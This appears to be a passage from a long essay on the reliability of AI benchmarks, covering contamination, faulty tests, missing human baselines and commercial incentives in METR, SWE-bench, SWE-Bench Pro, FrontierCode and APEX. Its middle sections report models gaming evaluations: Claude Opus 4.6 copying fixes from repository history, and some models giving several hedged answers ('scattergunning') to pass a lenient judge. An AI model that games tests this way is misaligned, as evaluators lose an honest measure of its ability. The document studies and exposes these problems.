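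Part of this gap probably comes from how the figures were produced. Naam derived the longer ones from the models' scores on other benchmarks, because METR had not measured those models directly. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible to complete. If the human times come from employees who know the code, they are shorter than the times METR would record for a newcomer. A fix that takes an employee 15 minutes could take a freelancer two hours, so the human times could differ eightfold even if the AI's performance were the same.

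Even so, an eightfold difference would leave a four- to fivefold gap. This fits METR's finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy for a colleague to accept.

### What a week-long baseline costs

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks become more expensive to make as models improve. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which surprised many academics in 2024. Human baselines for week-long tasks could easily cost more.

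At $119 an hour, the rate for experts in TasteVal, paying four people to spend an hour each on a task costs $476, and paying them for a 40-hour week each costs about $19,000. But METR counts only successful attempts. If people succeed 22% of the time, as the human curve suggests for METR's longest tasks, getting four successes would take about 18 week-long attempts and cost about $87,000. A set of 30 such tasks would cost about $2.6 million in wages, not including the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

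Higher hourly pay would make each attempt more expensive but might reduce the total cost if it led more people to finish. Finding 18 qualified people who can each spare a full week also takes time. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so by the time a seven-month study ends, its tasks suit models with about a quarter of the current horizon.

To reduce these costs, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how long a task would take a person from models' results. It uses tasks with known human times to learn how difficulty for AI relates to working time, then applies this relationship to new tasks. The method would have trouble in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, where models' results on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost the same. It also can't provide an independent check on how models compare with people, since the human times would come from the models' performance.

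For still longer projects, one person's working time may be the wrong measure. Cotra points out that it is almost impossible to divide a one-hour bug fix among several people, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, and many large projects may partly be collections of shorter tasks too. If so, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

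One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need from start to finish. A year-long project that a team could complete in three weeks would count as a three-week task. That would probably be a better measure of what makes a project hard, but each attempt would occupy a team of professionals for weeks.

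## SWE-bench: a public coding test that lost its value, and its private successors

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, and so does the best-documented case of a benchmark that was partly in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding from August 2024 until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had found that models had been trained on some of the solutions and that many of the automatic checks rejected correct work. Keeping a test private prevents only the first problem, so a private successor can still reject correct programs.

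### How OpenAI built the test

Open-source projects publish their code, usually on the website GitHub. When a user reports a bug there, in a post called an issue, a programmer can submit a change that fixes it, called a pull request. The pull request often includes tests, small programs that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change.

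The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of 2,294 such episodes from 12 Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. It passes if the programmer's new tests succeed and the older tests, which cover the rest of the program, still do.

Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Three developers reviewed each task, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the total number of developers as 93. They judged whether the tasks were fair but did not solve them, so the test has no expert baseline. Many of the tasks are also small. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counted 161 that need a change of only one or two lines.

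OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that when the benchmark launched in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best scaffold then available. A year later the top score was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI began with the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details that were not in the issue. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the issue, and the other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

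One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another task, the original fix repaired three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, where faults are most likely to turn up. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the whole test is faulty, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI estimated earlier. Some of the other tasks may have tests that are too lenient and let wrong fixes pass. An audit that starts from failures won't find these.

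Faulty tests limit how high an honest score can be. If no one could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above the 80.9% reached in early 2026.

Scores have since gone well past that ceiling. Morph, a company that sells AI coding services, collects developers' reported results on its page *SWE-bench Pro*. The highest listed there for SWE-bench Verified is 95.0%, or 475 tasks, by Claude Fable 5. At most 418 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed names from the project's conventions or remembered them from training. Some of the faulty tasks may also have been very hard but possible, since OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible".

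### How OpenAI showed that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task was to fix an issue in Django, a tool for building websites. Its tests required an option called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the option had appeared around Django 4.1, so its training data evidently included information about later versions of Django than the one it was fixing.

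To check more widely for memorized answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and original fix, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. An AI judge rated how much task-specific information the responses contained. All three models produced answers from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

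A questioner that knows the answer can reveal it by accident, so OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for leaks. After that check, it is hard to doubt that models from three companies had memorized some of the fixes. But OpenAI did not say how many, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without having memorized it. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much memorization raised the models' scores.

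### Measuring how much exposure adds

Another method compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. SWE-rebench supplies newer GitHub tasks for this purpose. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* gives Claude Opus 4.5 43.8% on the January 2026 tasks, 37 points below its 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, so it could not have trained on fixes from January.

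Most of those 37 points could still come from harder tasks. The sample is also small. All the percentages on the page are consistent with a set of 48 tasks, which would give each score a standard error of up to 7 points.

An older model can help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose a new model, trained on data up to the end of 2025, solves 80% of the tasks from 2025 and 55% of those from 2026. An older model, trained on data up to 2024, solves 50% and 40%. The older model had seen neither group, so its drop of 10 points suggests that the 2026 tasks are harder. The new model's score dropped by 25 points, and the extra 15 points estimate how much exposure raised its score on the 2025 tasks. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is often only roughly true.

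The cleanest way to check whether models have already seen a test is to write a new one that matches it in everything except age. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public set of school word problems on which leading models scored above 90%. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. The human solve rate matters most, because if people find both sets equally hard, a model that does worse on the new one has probably seen the old one.

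Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems (an early draft of the paper said 13%), and several families of models showed consistent drops. The most advanced models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word also tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), so memorization explains some of the drop but far from all of it. Even the models with the largest drops still solved many of the new problems.

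Later work changed existing problems instead of writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from Apple, found that models did worse when only the numbers in GSM8k problems changed, and that adding one irrelevant sentence cut accuracy by up to 65%. The second result is better evidence of fragile reasoning than of memorization, because an irrelevant sentence makes the problem itself more confusing.

No one has published a second set of problems matched to SWE-bench Verified in difficulty. Making one would require new bugs in real programs, and programmers to attempt both sets. School problems are easier to write, and many people can test whether two sets of them are equally hard.

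### SWE-Bench Pro and its three sets

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. It has three sets, with different access:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Tasks public? | Scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private code | No | Yes |

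All the open-source projects use copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require software built on the code to remain open. Deng and colleagues expect these licenses to deter companies from training on the code. But the code is online, so models may have been trained on it anyway. Only the commercial code is private, and even that passes through AI companies' servers whenever Scale tests their models.

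The tasks are also larger, with the average solution changing 107 lines in 4.1 files. To avoid the pylint problem, people added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests use. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Most of what the two models got right therefore depended on knowing what the tests would check.

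### How much of the public-private gap is contamination?

Models do worse on the commercial set. The table pairs scores from runs under similar conditions. The first five rows come from Deng and colleagues, and the last four come from Scale's 2026 results, as Morph reprints them.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
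| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The gap looks much larger when the runs have different cost limits. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% with a public score of 42.7%, a difference of 34 points, but that public run did not have the $2 limit per task. With the limit, the model scored 17.6% on the public set, so the limit accounts for 25 of the 34 points.

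The remaining gap could have an innocent cause, as it does in APEX. Startup code may be messier and less well documented than a popular open-source project. Training may also have made models familiar with the open-source projects, as an experienced contributor would be, even if it didn't include the particular fix. That familiarity raises the public score, but it is more like expertise than cheating.

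The 2026 models all score between 50% and 62% on the public set, so they should lose similar amounts if difficulty alone explains the losses. GPT-5.4 loses 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which could mean that it had more exposure to the public tasks. The evidence is weak, because each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points and this pair is the most extreme of the six possible comparisons among the four models.

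The held-out set could settle part of the question. The gap between public and commercial scores is the sum of two smaller ones:

(public − held-out) + (held-out − commercial).

The public and held-out tasks come from the same kind of project, so a gap between their scores would point to training or tuning on the published tasks. The rest of any difference between scores on the public tasks and on private code would come from differences between open-source and private code, including any fixes that models had read on GitHub. Scale built the held-out set to check for overfitting, but Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says that the held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

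When OpenAI ran its questioning method on SWE-Bench Pro in early 2026, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Together with the modest gaps in the table, this suggests that harder or less familiar code accounts for most of the difference, at least for models of that time.

### Copied fixes and a second faulty test

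Models could also find answers without remembering them. GitHub projects come with a history of every change, and the files that Scale supplied for each task included later changes, among them the correct fix. A user of mini-swe-agent, the scaffold behind Scale's highest scores, reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's developers fixed the problem within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version produced its published scores. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

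Keeping a task private doesn't protect it if its files contain the answer. If the commercial tasks also came with their repository history, a model could copy fixes on both sets and have only a small gap between its scores. Claude Opus 4.6's gap of 4.8 points therefore doesn't prove that it solved the tasks without copying. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting later history and cutting off internet access.

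OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. The next day, a programmer who had audited 100 of its tasks published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Many of the tests hardly check the requested feature. One task is to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another set of tests requires a wrong answer. It checks whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the code must return "false" to pass.

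OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks in the public set. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Some of the broken tests are too lenient, so subtracting these figures from 100% would understate the highest score a model could honestly reach. Without those, 170 to 180 tasks have tests that may reject correct work, which puts the ceiling at about 75–77%. OpenAI reports that the best score on the same 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests the reviewers thought would reject a correct solution.

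An audit by the company Datacurve, which Morph summarizes, gives almost the same ceiling. It found that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. If a model's true success rate is a, its expected score is

0.76a + 0.085(1 − a).

A perfect model would score 76%, and one that solves half the tasks would score about 42%. The test therefore shrinks a real difference of 50 points to about 34, and keeping the test private would not fix this.

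### Which SWE-Bench Pro score is current?

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale's leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial one. The highest developer-reported score is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which Scale has not listed. Scaffolds account for part of such differences. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% with OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% with Scale's, although GPT-5.4 scored about the same with both. The Center for AI Safety runs every model with the same scaffold. To check its set-up, it first reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

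Looser limits also explain some of the rise since 2025. GPT-5 scored 25.9% when Scale capped the cost of each attempt and 41.8% when it did not, so removing the cap could account for about 16 points of the 57-point rise from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public set, with 642 tasks that it had validated. Models now work offline, and a fresh copy of the system grades the result. Scale reports that the original fixes pass the tests for all 642 tasks, which rules out tests that are impossible to pass. Some tests could still be too strict, for example by requiring the function names used in the original fix. Detecting this requires running the tests on other correct solutions.

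### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge the change?

Even sound tests check only whether a program works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected roughly half of them. That figure accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would.

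FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 of their own open-source projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the maintainer's other criteria it meets, such as readable code, and the important criteria count for more.

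Several of the checks address the faults in SWE-bench. If a model chooses a different function name, an AI tool adapts the tests to it, so a correct solution to the pylint task would no longer fail. Task authors also submit deliberately bad work to expose lenient tests, and an unusual but valid solution to expose overly strict ones. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't check this figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the next version "Not enough info".

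The projects are public, and maintainers based some tasks on chains of earlier pull requests, so a model may have read parts of a real solution, though not the task or its grading criteria.

The standard is demanding. In one published example, the model has to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, but the solution scores zero because a later change to the function could send the lines of one warning to different places. OpenAI counted unstated requirements like this as a fault in SWE-bench, but Cognition includes them deliberately, reasoning that a good programmer would infer them from the code. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, but a human contributor would probably hear about it in review and fix it quickly.

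Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, again tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in its comparison. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, so any comparison with earlier scores depends on which tasks they cover.

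The model's score of 49.1% differs from the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. That share is about 58% if version 2.0 uses the first version's scoring and acceptable solutions earn 85% of the available points on average.

FrontierCode has a human standard but no expert baseline. Its maintainers set the rules for their own projects, and Cognition has published no scores for other programmers on the same tasks. A skilled programmer who is new to a project would also miss some of its conventions. If such programmers passed 60% of the tasks on the first attempt, Fable 5.2 would already be close to their level.

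## APEX: a closed test set for bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors

Like FrontierCode, Mercor's APEX has private scored tasks and no expert baseline. The 400 tasks cover the work of investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. For two sister tests, APEX-Agents and APEX-Accounting, Mercor handled secrecy differently and had experts redo some of the tasks.

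### How the test works

For APEX-v1-extended, the late 2025 version, 137 experts wrote 100 private tasks for each profession. Mercor also published 100 separate examples. Each task consists of a request, source documents and a rubric of about 15 criteria. The model gets all the documents at once and replies in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the reply. Mercor ran every model eight times.

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller first version. The experts who wrote its tasks had passed an interview and a paid trial, and the tasks would take a professional 3.5 hours on average. Three AI judges voted on each criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient, giving marks about 6 points higher than the other two. The extended version uses Gemini as its only judge, so lenient marking may explain part of the rise in GPT-5's score from 64.2% to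 67.0%, although the tasks also changed.

One published example is the buyout case involving the private equity firm TPG, with a net yearly return of 29.79%, give or take 0.3 points. That return is the rate at which investors' money would have to grow each year to match what they get back after fees.

The criterion is strict. Suppose investors put in $100 million and receive a single payment five years later. A return of 29.79% then means a payment of $368 million (100 × 1.2979⁵). The tolerance allows anything from about $364 million to $373 million, so an answer fails if its payment is off by little more than 1%. If the fund's managers keep 20% of the profit and a model forgets to subtract it, the model will calculate a payment of $435 million and a return of 34.2%. A banker would call that a serious mistake, but on a rubric of 15 equal criteria the model would lose about 7 points, provided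 that no other criterion depends on the figure.

Equal weights can matter more in law. In another published example, a musician's widower asks who owned the copyright in her albums. The rubric has 22 criteria. One requires the answer to take the form of a legal memo. Another, which decides the case, requires it to say that the albums were not "works made for hire". An answer that got this point and the original owner wrong but met the other 20 criteria would score 91% while giving the client bad advice. Fennelly and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an answer scoring 60% might be useless.

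### A gap between models and experts that no one measured

The abstract of the first APEX paper refers to "a large gap" between even the best models and human experts. No experts did the tasks in the study, so the gap can only be the difference between GPT-5's 64.2% and a perfect score. Experts wrote the requests and rubrics, and they marked one model's answers on all 5,818 criteria so that Mercor could check its AI judges, which agreed with the experts 89% of the time.

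Treating 100% as the expert level assumes that a banker who had never seen the rubric would think of everything its author listed. That assumption can be far off, since the accountants averaged 37% on Mercor's month-end tasks.

Mercor made a similar claim when it expanded the test. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) wrote in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* that the best models were "failing to meet the production bar", meaning that their work was not good enough to use. The first paper sets no such bar and mentions only that Mercor's legal partners suspect a model's usefulness changes at certain scores.

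### Why the public examples produced lower scores

In its paper on the extended version, Mercor compared ten models' scores on the 400 private tasks and the 100 public examples. If the models had memorized the public examples, they should have scored higher on them. Nine of the ten scored lower on the public examples, by up to 11.9 points.

The gap between the two scores has two parts. If a model can solve a share a of the private tasks and b of the public ones by its own ability, and has memorized a share m of the public ones, then

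public score − private score = (b − a) + m(1 − b).

The first part is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of memorization. The gap measures memorization only if b equals a, meaning the two sets are equally hard for that model.

A lower score on the public tasks doesn't rule out contamination, because those tasks may be harder. Suppose a model solves 65% of the private tasks and, without memorization, would solve 45% of the public ones. If it has memorized the answers to 15% of the public tasks, its public score is 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55, or about 53%, which is still 12 points below its private score.

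Mercor released the examples along with the results, after the ten models had been trained, so the models could not have trained on the examples themselves. The gap must therefore come from the tasks, and the two sets differ in their average numbers of criteria and source documents. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for a leading model on the 400 tasks is about 2 points, which implies that a random split into 400 and 100 tasks would usually produce a gap of less than 5 points.

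A random split is also the simplest way to make two sets equally hard. Mercor could have written 500 tasks and published a random 100 of them. A large gap between a later model's scores on the two sets would then have been good evidence that it had trained on the public tasks. Without a random split, a later model that scored the same on both sets might have learned the public tasks, or might be better at whatever made them harder.

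Mercor has since written new private tasks for several well-known public benchmarks, and the results show the same problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the public questions and 61.0% on Mercor's, so the new ones are probably easier. On SWE-bench Verified, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives these scores:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Difference (points) |
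|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | −17.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% | +0.9 |

Comparing the models with each other is more informative than any single difference, because all four were tested on the same two sets of tasks. Fable 5 leads DeepSeek's model by 13 points on the public tasks but trails it by 4 on the new ones, which suggests that its lead came from something specific to the public set, such as memorized fixes. With only 50 new tasks, each new score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the models' order on those tasks is weak evidence of which is better.

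### APEX-Agents, which Mercor published in full

APEX tests written answers, while APEX-Agents, released in January 2026, tests whether a model can navigate a project's files. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects, each over 5 to 10 days. Team members took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the client. Their emails, spreadsheets and slides became the files that the model has to work with, an average of 166 per project.

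One task is to calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company. The AI model has to find the share price implied by the team's valuation model, divide it by the earnings per share in the annual accounts, and round to two decimal places. Tasks have four criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them for the task to count as solved. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at launch, 24.0%.

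Mercor had experts who were new to the tasks do 96 of the original 480 from scratch. This could have provided a human baseline, but Vidgen and colleagues report how long the experts took and not how many tasks they got right. The experts averaged 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimate of 1.70. Vidgen and colleagues call this an overestimate of 33%, but that figure uses the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark. For the same 96 tasks, the overestimate is 24%. The exercise also revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, which Mercor corrected.

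All 480 tasks went online with their rubrics and model answers, so anyone could train on them. Mercor did so with the company Trajectory Labs. According to a Mercor post reproduced on Backlist's *@mercor_ai* (2026), training raised the pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, from 5% to 25%, slightly above the best score of any model in January. Mercor doesn't say in the post whether the 25% is for tasks left out of the training. Part of the gain is memorization unless it is, in which case the model learned something general about this kind of work.

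### What changed in version 1.1

By summer 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash had the top score on the original version, 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Model releases*. In July Mercor noticed that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, which it calls scattergunning. The judge checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could pass by giving one answer based on the mean and another based on the median.

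Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, describe the revised test of September 2026. Its main changes push scores in different directions:

- Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession and added missing information to the project files, which raised scores overall.
- A new judge gives no credit for a criterion if the model hedged, which cost some older models more than 20 points.
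- Mercor repaired the models' tools and installed the software packages they most often tried to use.

Much of the added information is in emails and other project messages, where a colleague might have said which method the team prefers. The models are told to search these messages, but they differ greatly in how often they do. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93% of its runs, and Kimi K3 in about 15%. Kimi K3's pass rate on a task was about 30 points higher when it searched. Some of the difference between models therefore comes from how often they search, which a developer could change quickly, especially with the tasks available for practice.

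The new judge also made mistakes in Mercor's check, wrongly rejecting 8% of the criteria that answers had met. If it made these errors at random on every task, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). The best models now score well above 72%, so the sample used for the check was probably harder to mark than ordinary answers.

The top score was 24.0% in January, 68.6% when version 1.1 came out on September 8, and 75.5% by the end of that month. The January score came from different tasks, a different judge and worse tools, so the increase does not show that the models' ability to do this work tripled.

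Claude Fable 5.1 allows a rough estimate of how much the revision added. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* still describes the 480 original tasks and lists the top three scores in each profession. Fable 5.1 has 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking, and it is not among the top three in law, so it scored at most 66.5% there. That makes an average of 62.5% or less, compared with 68.6% on version 1.1. The revision seems to have added at least 6 points for this model. (The page may list the average share of criteria met instead of the share of tasks solved. In that case the revision added more, because the first figure is never lower than the second.)

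Most of the rise therefore happened on the original tasks. Some of it must be real progress, since scores on Mercor's private tests have risen too. The rest could come from scattergunning or from training on the published tasks, but we can't tell from the public scores how much each of the three contributed.

### APEX-Accounting and its invented companies

For APEX-Accounting, Mercor returned to a private test set. It worked with Ramp, a finance software company, to invent ten companies, each with its own accounts, contracts and invoices. Mercor checked the documents against public sources to make sure models couldn't have seen them before. In one task, a charity holds $15,000 that it may spend only with a donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 released the money without that permission, relying on a report by the charity's program director.

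Mercor selected the tasks for difficulty. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, on which leading models scored "consistently high", and kept the hardest 16 from each of the companies where three models did worst. Fable 5's average score of 56.4% in July 2026 thus reflects the tasks models do worst on, and is weak evidence of how much ordinary bookkeeping they can do. Fable 5 met every criterion in only 9.5% of its attempts.

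An eleventh company, with ten tasks, is public. Eight of the nine models scored higher on it than on the private set, by as much as 13.8 points. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the company Mercor published was the one of the eleven on which models had scored highest, and Mercor published it only when it released the benchmark. The public set is also so small that Fable 5's gap of 11.5 points has a margin of error of about 15.

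This benchmark comes closest to having a human baseline. As a final check, Mercor had experts do 20 tasks they had never seen, using only the request and the company's files. Their answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria. Treated as a score, their agreement with the official answers is almost 99%, which is far above any model's score and above the 37% that accountants averaged on four simplified tasks.

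The two figures are hard to reconcile. The experts who built the benchmark had about twice as much experience as the other group, so if the checkers came from the same pool as the builders, they were more senior. They may also have had more time. The check was meant to find faulty tasks, so Mercor may have let an expert correct a careless slip before comparing the answers. The 99% probably shows what experienced accountants can achieve when accuracy matters more than speed, and the 37% what less experienced ones achieve in a few hours. If so, models have outperformed the less experienced accountants but not the experienced ones.

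### Current scores

The table gives the top scores on November 22, 2026. Mercor now calls APEX-v1-extended APEX-1.

| Test | Scored tasks | Public? | What the score counts | At release | Late September 2026 | November 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | 400 | No | Average share of criteria met | 67.0% (GPT-5) | 75.6% | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 | Yes | Tasks with every criterion met | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 75.5% | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
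| APEX-Accounting | 160, now 100 | No | Average share of criteria met | 56.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 61.8% | 71.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

APEX-Agents has the highest score of the three tests, even though it is the only one that gives no partial credit. It is also the only one whose scored tasks are public, so contamination could have raised its score. But the three tests were never matched in difficulty, and the APEX-Agents tasks may just be easier, since many require a single figure as the answer and Mercor rewrote the tasks to be clearer.

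The rise on APEX-1 is the best evidence of progress, because the tasks are private and their number hasn't changed. The top model now misses 19% of the criteria, compared with 33% a year ago. Investment banking was GPT-5's weakest field in the first version, but Gemini 4 Argon scores 83.6% there, above its average. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 100 tasks for APEX-Accounting without explaining what happened to the other 60, so some of the rise since July may come from the change in tasks.

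### What Mercor sells and what outsiders can check

Mercor's main business is supplying AI developers with experts and with training data written by those experts. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $450 million in October 2025. Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks built by "the same expert network" as its benchmarks, and in its *APEX newsletter* it prints the leaderboard above an offer of training data.

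The claims about a large gap and a production bar both served Mercor's interest in showing that models still need expert teaching, and neither was based on measured human performance. The accounting paper also concludes that progress will come mainly from accounting-specific training, which Mercor sells. But Mercor published Barton's study, in which Claude scored 100%, and it disclosed the scattergunning problem and took down the affected scores. Its interest seems to have influenced how it described the early results more than the results themselves.

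A developer can buy practice material from the people who write the test. Tasks by the same experts, with rubrics in the same style, could raise a model's APEX score even if no private task leaked. The gain would be partly real skill and partly familiarity with what earns points on Mercor's rubrics. Mercor doesn't publish which developers have bought which data, so outsiders can't tell whether a leading model had this advantage.

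Outsiders can inspect APEX-1's 100 examples and the APEX-Accounting company that was made public, but they have to trust Mercor on the private tasks and the scores. They can check APEX-Agents much more thoroughly, because its tasks, rubrics and software are all available, though its instructions conflict on the step limit. The default is 250 steps per task in the Mercor (2026) release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but 100 in the copy on Harbor, a site for running benchmarks, where it is described as matching the leaderboard.

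Anyone could also use the public tasks to measure the missing human baseline. At 1.37 hours per task, one attempt at each of the 240 tasks in version 1.1 would take about 330 hours and cost roughly $50,000 if the professionals were paid $150 an hour.

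## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: who may see a private test, and how both were saturated

FrontierMath tests mathematics and ARC-AGI tests abstract puzzle-solving, so neither measures paid professional work. They are useful for studying private test sets because their makers have documented who could see the hidden tasks and how later models scored. Outsiders can't learn as much about Mercor's private tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had come close to the maximum score on both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

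### What OpenAI paid for and what it could see

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, and a program could check the answers. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model.

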